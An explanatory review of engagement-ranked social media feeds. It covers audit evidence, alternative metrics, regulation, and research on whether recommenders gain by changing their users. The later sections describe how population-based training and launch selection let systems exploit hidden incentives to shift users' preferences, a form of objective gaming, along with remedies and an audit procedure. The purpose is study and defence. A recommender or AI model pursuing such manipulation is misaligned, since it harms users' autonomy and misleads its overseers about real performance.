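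In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed people the tweets they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US Twitter users through an online crowd-working site. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown, and the researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all of these in random order, without knowing which list a tweet came from. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If the tweet was political, they also judged its leaning, whether it attacked the other side and how it made them feel about each side.

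The differences below are in standard deviations, relative to the chronological list.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

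Users liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall, but they liked the political ones less. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site, so time spent and stated preference conflicted for political content. Users also felt more of every emotion measured, although Milli and colleagues had expected only happiness to rise.

They then built a third list for each person from the same 20 or so tweets, putting the ones the person wanted to see first. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement list. Partisanship fell almost entirely because the list dropped tweets by the other side, and hostility fell because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People's feelings about either side did not differ significantly between this list and the engagement list.

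A small change, breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility instead of at random, sharply reduced hostile content without showing readers more tweets from their own side.

The evidence is strong that the ranking amplified hostile posts beyond what people got by choosing whom to follow, because each person served as their own comparison and labels from GPT-4 gave similar results. The result for stated preferences is more tentative because it comes from an exploratory analysis of a small pool of tweets, about half of which engagement ranking had picked. Civil posts from the other side may have been too rare to be chosen. Participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

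Politics may be a special case. Milli and colleagues cite a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues that defined groups by race or religion. In that study, engagement ranking showed people more of their own group than ranking by stated preference did.

### What else a system could optimise

Each alternative to engagement replaces one set of errors with another.

| Measure | What it captures | Who can game it | Main cost |
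|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys | What people say about an item or a feed | Organised groups of respondents | Few answers, and interruptions for users |
| Retention | Whether people come back | The platform's own teams, with notifications | Months of waiting, and habit counts as success |
| Delayed satisfaction | Whether the time still seems well spent a day or a month later | Creators who make people feel virtuous | Faded memories that rarely point to one item |
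| Explicit instructions | What people ask the feed to contain | Creators who mislabel posts to match popular requests | Effort for users, and instructions that go out of date |
| Quality scores | Whether content meets a set standard | Creators who copy the outward signs of quality | Someone has to choose the standard and defend it |
| Bridging scores | Approval from people who usually disagree | Groups who pose as opponents | Useful posts that only one side values sink |

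Suppose 60% of left-wing viewers and 5% of right-wing viewers approve of one post, while 30% and 25% approve of another. With equal numbers of viewers on each side, the first post ranks higher on average approval, by 32.5% to 27.5%. Under a bridging score equal to the lower of a post's two approval rates, the second ranks higher, by 25% to 5%.

Engagement can also be gamed. Mick describes how X labels posts that fish for replies, and quotes X's statement that predicted replies to these posts don't count in the ranking. The public code doesn't include the final switch for this rule, so the rule may not be active.

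A platform can keep its predictions of behaviour and use surveys to set the weights. Suppose it shows posts at random to a sample of users and asks whether each was worth their time. People say yes for 70% of the posts they like, 40% of those they reply to and 50% of those they do neither to, and hardly anyone does both. The expected share of "yes" answers for a post is then

$$0.5 + 0.2\,P_{\text{like}} - 0.1\,P_{\text{reply}}$$

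In the earlier example, the holiday photo now scores about 0.52 and the provocative claim 0.50, so the photo ranks first. Replies have gone from ten times the weight of a like to a negative weight. The platform has to repeat the survey regularly, because creators will start designing posts to attract likes, and a like will then mean less.

Most deployed cases with published results involve quality scores. Facebook's demotion of clickbait and YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos, described earlier, both reduced engagement at first and raised it later. But the measure of success was still activity or watch time, so neither result shows that a quality score would be worth adopting if it permanently lowered engagement.

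### Telling the feed what to show

In 2025 and 2026, platforms began to let people describe their interests directly. In October 2025, the head of Instagram presented a test version of a tool for choosing topics (Vicente, 2026, *Why do our algorithms want to talk to us?*). Threads, another Meta app, introduced "Dear Algo", a feature that lets users ask for more or less of something.

Facebook followed in October 2026. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) explains that users can add topics to a list or write in their own words what they want more or less of, and that recommendations change within the same session. Large language models interpret the text. A user could ask for more smartphone reviews but fewer promotional videos (Kumari, 2026, *Tired of AI slop?*), a distinction that a click can't express.

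The earlier Instagram tool did not accept "posts from people I follow" as an interest, or a request for fewer advertisements, according to Engadget's *Don't like your Facebook feed?*. Users could therefore choose topics but not change the balance between friends, strangers and advertisers. Meta gives no figures on whether people who used the Facebook tool were more satisfied. Some users hoped the Instagram tool would reduce endless scrolling, but Vicente suspected that a finely tuned feed could keep people on the app for longer.

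It is also unclear what happens when an instruction and later behaviour conflict. Meta says only that it combines the text with what it already knows about a user's tastes. Suppose a user's predicted score is 0.60 for gossip videos and 0.35 for hiking videos. The user asks for less gossip, and the system halves the gossip score to 0.30, so hiking comes first. Then the user watches a few gossip clips that friends have sent, and the predicted score for gossip rises to 0.75. The system halves this to 0.375, so gossip ranks above hiking again while the instruction is still in force.

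A fixed limit, such as one gossip video in 20, would always put the user's instruction ahead of their viewing behaviour. That suits someone who wrote the instruction to guard against their own impulses, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, but not someone whose interests have changed. Viewing behaviour can't distinguish the two, because both watch the clips. The platform could ask the user, and it could also randomly assign users with such conflicts to different rules and survey them a month later. Waiting for more viewing data won't work, because a system that follows the instruction shows few gossip videos and so collects little new evidence about them.

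Written instructions from users could also improve the behavioural data. Some participants in the study by Cen and colleagues ignored things they liked in order to steer their feed. People have less reason to do this if they can write what they want and believe the system will follow it.

### Feeds without personalisation

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that doesn't use profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. The rule applies to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, which means they have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The option doesn't have to be the default or chronological, so a list of the most popular videos in a country could qualify. Article 27 requires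 online platforms, except those run by small firms, to state the main parameters of their recommenders and the reasons for their relative importance, but it doesn't require them to publish numerical weights.

Australia's government proposed a different choice on 8 September 2026. Platforms would have to notify new and existing users and let them choose whether their default feed shows personalised recommendations or posts from the friends and creators they follow. NPR's *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (2026) reports that the choice would apply to people over 16 and that penalties could reach A$109.2 million. The proposal was still a draft open to comment, and the government expected to introduce the bill before the end of the year, according to The Straits Times' *Australia targets social-media algorithms with new user-choice rules* (2026).

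Much depends on which feed people get if they ignore the notification. Pearlman (2026) writes in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts would have preferred the default to be a feed without algorithmic recommendations. How easily users can find the setting also matters. The Straits Times reports that EU regulators complained that platforms had not made opting out simple enough.

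Neither choice changes the objective of the personalised feed for people who keep it. People who leave it also lose any useful filtering it did, such as Facebook's demotion of unreliable sources. The experiment on X suggests that leaving may not reverse effects the algorithm has already had.

### The case for engagement

Engagement data cost almost nothing to collect and cover every user. Someone who sees 400 videos a day and answers one survey question a week gives one answer for every 2,800 videos. Behaviour also reveals interests that people would not admit to in a survey or think to mention. Engagement data are also hard to dispute inside a company because they record events, such as a user pressing play, whereas a team that proposes a quality score has to defend its definition of quality.

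Stated preferences have their own faults. People may ask for documentaries and never watch them. Ratings of single items also miss repetition, since a user may want to see each of ten similar videos but not all ten in a row. They also leave out effects on other people. A reader who enjoys attacks on the other party will rate them highly. This is consistent with the Twitter audit, where ranking by stated preference left such attacks about as common as before.

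An easier compromise is to rank mostly by engagement and use surveys as a check on launches. A platform could refuse any change that lowers the share of users who call their time well spent, however much it increases viewing. Reliably detecting a fall from 60% to 58% takes about 9,500 answers from each arm of the experiment. If 2% of the people invited respond, the platform must invite 475,000 users per arm, which is easy for a large platform but impossible for most small ones. The check also assumes that users' standards stay the same, but months on a feed may change what they regard as time well spent, and therefore how they answer.

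## Checking whether the system gains by changing its users

If months of using a feed can change what people consider time well spent, a platform could raise its score by changing its users instead of serving them better. This worry combines three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What would show it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The system changes its users | Differences between people randomly assigned to different feeds | Field experiments on a few platforms |
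| The system scores better when it changes them | A higher score from changed users than from unchanged ones | Mostly models and simulations |
| Training or selection finds this route and follows it | More change under one way of training than another, at equal accuracy | Simulations |

One of these claims can be true of a system while the others are false. A feed that makes people angry may drive them away, which lowers its score. A recommender might also gain when its users' tastes narrow, even though nothing in its training connects the narrowing with the gain.

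### Incentives that training may or may not find

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Its score rises if it gets better at predicting or if its users become easier to predict. They use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in a system's input data that its own outputs cause. The shift may change who uses the service or what they like. It can be welcome, as when a collision warning makes a driver brake and prevents the predicted crash.

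They use four words to describe an incentive for such a shift.

- It is present if the behaviour would improve the score.
- It is hidden if the learner would not pick up the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training.
- It is revealed if the learner would pick it up under those conditions.
- It is pursued if the trained system actually behaves that way.

Suppose a news app predicts football fans' clicks well and everyone else's badly. Driving everyone else away would raise its accuracy, which creates an incentive to do so. This incentive stays hidden if training only compares each prediction with the click that follows, but a step that scores whole versions of the app after a month could reveal it. Even then, the app might not learn to drive people away, perhaps because it is too hard to predict which articles make them leave.

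Good behaviour doesn't prove that training hid the incentive to change users, because the learner may have been too weak to exploit it. Krueger and colleagues built tests so simple that any learner would pursue an incentive once training revealed it.

### The supervised unit test

In software, a unit test is a small check with a known right answer. In this test, the learner predicts two numbers each round, $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$, without any inputs, and its loss is the squared error. Both true numbers vary at random around zero, so the best prediction of each is zero. The one loophole is that if $\hat y_2$ exceeds 0.5, the first number is exactly zero in the next round.

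Suppose each number normally has a variance of 1. A learner that predicts zero for both has an average loss of 2 per round. A learner that keeps $\hat y_2$ just above 0.5 predicts the second number slightly worse, with a loss of about 1.25, but has no loss on the first, so its total loss is lower.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each prediction to reduce the current round's error. Moving $\hat y_2$ towards zero always reduces that error on average. The reduction in error on the first number comes a round later, and the calculation doesn't attribute it to $\hat y_2$, so plain gradient descent passed the test.

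Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, population-based training, which runs many copies of the same learner in parallel. At regular intervals, it compares their latest losses, replaces the worst 20% with duplicates of the best 20%, and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. Occasionally, noise pushes one copy's $\hat y_2$ above 0.5. That copy's loss then tends to fall, because the first number has stopped varying, and the outer loop duplicates the copy along with its current value of $\hat y_2$. Gradient descent pulls the duplicates' values back towards zero, but selection keeps restoring the high values.

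Learners trained this way often failed when populations were large. Shorter intervals also led to more failures because they gave the outer loop more opportunities to select.

Another of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current round's score by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. Training counts only the current round's score, so a myopic learner should always defect. A plain reinforcement-learning method did, but adding population-based training often produced cooperation.

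Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop compared learners on a single round. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the round before, so its current score includes the reward for its earlier move. Even without an outer loop, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move, failed in 10 of 30 runs for much the same reason, though those failures required an unusual starting point.

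### Swapping learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves every learner to a different copy of the environment after each round. A learner with a high $\hat y_2$ still makes the next round easier, but the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. The first learner's score does not improve relative to the others, so the outer loop stops favouring it. Swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level without an outer loop. The main exception was the prisoner's dilemma with ten learners and selection after every round, where cooperation still reached 20%.

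It did not work in their simulated news recommender, which has ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users a type of article increases their interest in it, and users who like what they see visit more often. The recommender learns to predict clicks by gradient descent. Every ten steps, the outer loop compares the accuracy of 20 copies of the recommender. Over 20 runs, adding the outer loop raised accuracy sooner, made users' interests drift faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster.

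In this simulation, more accurate recommenders move users more with or without the outer loop, so the fairest comparison is at equal accuracy. Above about 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with the outer loop caused more drift than the others, but below that level they caused less. Krueger and colleagues built drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that an outer loop can increase it.

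The copies of the news environment start with the same users, but the users' interests soon diverge between copies, so the best recommendation in one copy may be wrong in another. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran the simulation with 100 random seeds. Swapping recommenders between copies slowed learning at first, which slowed the drift in users' interests. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, because they could no longer overfit to one copy, and users' interests ended up drifting more.

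### Tuning and launch decisions as an outer loop

A platform can have an outer loop without population-based training, because engineers keep some versions and discard others when they tune settings, choose among trained models and decide what to launch. If they judge versions by a long-run metric, they can end up favoring versions that change users, even if every model predicts only the next click. This happened with the 50-round test in the two-topic example.

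Small effects can add up over many launches. Suppose engineers test 20 versions each quarter that predict equally well but change users in different ways. These changes raise or lower long-run clicks, with a standard deviation of 0.5%. The best of the 20 will on average raise clicks by about 0.9%. If engineers can identify that version and launch it each quarter, and the gains add up, clicks will be about 7.5% higher after two years, entirely because the system has changed its users, even though nobody planned this.

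This kind of selection works only if each version gets credit for the users it has changed. Ordinary A/B tests do this because they keep each person in the same arm throughout. Reassigning everyone to a random arm each day would be the closest equivalent to context swapping. But it would also spread the effects of lasting harm, such as the loss of trust after weeks of clickbait, across all the arms, so a harmful version would look better than it should.

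### Evidence from real platforms

Krueger et al. and Farquhar et al. worked entirely in simulation, so neither paper shows that selection has shaped a deployed recommender to change its users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan et al., 2022) says that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice.

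In a 2026 field experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, users started following conservative activists, which is evidence that a deployed system changed its users. The experiment could not show whether X had selected its algorithm for that effect.

The bedtime campaign that Luo and colleagues studied is more relevant to whether a system gains by changing its users. The rise in late-night use lasted, so a team that chose ranking rules by measuring late-night use eight weeks later would have kept the bonus.

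In Luo and colleagues' theoretical model, however, the effect persists only if the recommender's later updates use reactions from the campaign week, so it can persist even if the users haven't changed. A platform could test this by excluding those reactions from the training data for a random half of the treated users. If late-night use stayed high in that half too, the users had probably changed.

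### Estimating the shift and penalising it

Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 that designers estimate a recommender's effect on preferences before launching it. Their method has three steps.

1. Fit a model to logs of what users saw and chose. The model estimates each user's current preferences from their history, and an assumed formula converts preferences into the probability of each choice.
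2. Simulate the new recommender with this model. Each predicted choice joins the history, the model updates the preferences, and the cycle repeats.
3. Compare the simulated preferences with a reference path, a course of change that the designers regard as safe.

They use two reference paths. One keeps the user's initial preferences, $u_0$, throughout. The other, $u_t^{\text{rand}}$, is how preferences would develop under random recommendations, a rough substitute for having no recommender. If the user chooses item $x_t$ when their preferences are $u_t$, engagement is $u_t^{\top}x_t$. The penalised objective also values the same item by both references:

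$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \left[u_t^{\top}x_t + \nu_1\,u_0^{\top}x_t + \nu_2\,(u_t^{\text{rand}})^{\top}x_t\right]$$

The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the references count.

Suppose a user initially values jazz at 0.3 and news at 0.6. Showing jazz ten times would raise its average value to 0.9, while random recommendations would raise it to 0.4. The value of news never changes. On engagement alone, ten jazz recommendations score 9 and ten news recommendations score 6. The penalized score also counts what the recommendations would be worth under the user's initial tastes and under the tastes that random recommendations would produce. With both of these terms weighted at 1, jazz scores 9 + 3 + 4 = 16 and news scores 6 + 6 + 6 = 18, so the system would recommend news. The penalty is the same whether the user resents the new taste for jazz or is delighted by it.

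Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who chose more predictably when they had certain preferences. A recommender could therefore gain engagement by shifting users toward those preferences. The table gives total scores for recommenders trained directly on these simulated users.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
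|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, from items that the same users would originally have found worthless. The penalty worked, but it reduced that recommender's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but few companies would agree. The penalised recommenders were trained on the quantities in the last two columns, so the improvement there is less surprising than it looks.

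In practice, designers would have to rely on a model learned from logs. When Carroll and colleagues used such a model to train and evaluate recommenders, it still ranked the penalised long-horizon recommender above the unpenalised one. But it estimated the unpenalised one's value, measured against the random-recommendation reference, at 1.48 instead of the true −1.83. A designer would have picked the right recommender but badly underestimated how much the other one changed its users. Real people may be harder to model than these users, whose choices followed a known formula.

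### Whose preferences should count

Choosing a reference path means deciding whose judgement counts when someone's preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight objectives for this situation and finds that each can either encourage unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be useful.

In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He objects at first, but seeing one makes him want more. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, as long-horizon recommenders do with clicks, the first conspiracy theory scores −100 and each later one +100, so converting him produces a net gain from the third step onwards. Judging every step by one fixed set of preferences avoids adding up reactions formed under different preferences, but it creates other problems.

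| Preferences used | What the system does to Bob | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Leaves him alone if he starts out opposed | If he starts out as a believer, it keeps him one, and draws him back if he loses interest |
| Final | Converts him immediately | Any change counts as a success if the changed person approves |
| Undisturbed | Leaves him alone | It also gives up changes that he would have been glad of |

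The drawback of using undisturbed preferences is clearer in a variation on the example. Diana is tired and doesn't want her digital trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has more energy, she wants the nudges. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, so a trainer that uses her undisturbed preferences never nudges her. No rule based on the numbers alone can make the trainer nudge Diana and also make the feed leave Bob alone.

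Judging recommendations by users' initial or undisturbed preferences can also hide harm. Clickbait gets good reactions until users lose trust in the feed. Users who had never been disappointed would still rate it highly, so a system that uses either set of preferences keeps showing it, as does a myopic system. A system that maximizes the sum of users' actual reactions over a longer horizon mostly avoids clickbait, but the same objective leads it to convert Bob.

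Carroll and colleagues also propose a stricter rule, which accepts a policy only if every version of the person that could result prefers it to inaction. For Bob and Diana, only inaction meets this rule. These constructed examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail on a real platform.

### Leaving user change out of the objective

Farquhar and colleagues try to remove the incentive itself. They separate out the "delicate" parts of the state, such as political beliefs, which are hard to assign a reward to and easy to manipulate. A path-specific objective then ignores any gain that an action produces by changing those parts:

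$$\text{score}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,U(a, Z_{\bar a})\,\right]$$

Here $U$ is the total reward, $Z$ is the delicate part of the state, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is what $Z$ would have been if the system had taken a default action $\bar a$ instead of $a$.

For the two-topic user, with B as the default, this calculation holds interest in A at 0.50 for all 50 rounds. Showing A then scores 25 clicks and showing B scores 27.5, so even a recommender with a long horizon chooses B.

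A path-specific objective doesn't require the system to keep users as they are. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can reach an ice cream faster by pushing a person into a river. An agent trained on a path-specific objective takes the long path instead, but it takes the short one if the person ends up in the river by accident.

In the news simulation, three versions of the objective slowed the drift in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But drift continued, because users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations caused some drift.

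The same can happen with the two-topic user. A path-specific recommender switches to A once something else has raised the user's interest in A above their interest in B, just as the myopic policy does. Its recommendations then raise interest in A further, even though it gets no credit for that increase.

Removing the incentive therefore protects users only if side effects are unlikely to be harmful, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because such preferences already withstand competing pressures, but they acknowledge that stability is hard to prove.

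The method needs a default action, so designers must again choose a reference. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues grouped it with objectives that are based on undisturbed preferences and can favour clickbait. Experiments alone can't measure the path-specific effect over more than one step, so designers have to estimate it with a model of users.

The two groups also define incentives differently. Farquhar and colleagues say an incentive exists only if the system gains through the change in users. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 definition also includes changes that are side effects, provided that every optimal policy changes users in some way. A recommender can therefore have an incentive to change users under the second definition but not the first.

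### A procedure for a real pipeline

An analyst with access to a platform's code and experiments could check it as follows.

1. List every step at which people or software keep one version and discard another, from training to launch. Record the metric for each step and how long after a change engineers measure it.
2. Mark the steps that score a version on people it has already served, since these can reveal an incentive that training alone would hide.
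3. Run the real tuning and selection code on simulated two-topic users. A myopic pipeline should choose B. If it chooses A, repeat the test with interest in A fixed at 0.50. A switch back to B would show that the pipeline was selecting for the change in users.
4. On the live system, compare the old and new versions in a randomised test like the one for jazz, ending with random items from a shared pool and a survey that includes people who have left.
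5. Use the daily draw that Google developed for advertisements to split each version's gain into an immediate part and a part that builds up over time. Suppose version X gains 0.5% immediately and 2% later, while version Y gains 1.5% immediately and 0.3% later. A long-run metric favours X, and the immediate effect favours Y.
6. Before launching X, use clicks on the random items from step 4 to check whether the later gain came from changed tastes or better matching.
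7. If tastes have changed, ask the people affected whether they welcome it, and ask people who haven't yet used X whether they would want the same change. If the two groups disagree, the platform has to decide whose answer counts, and should record its reasons before the launch.
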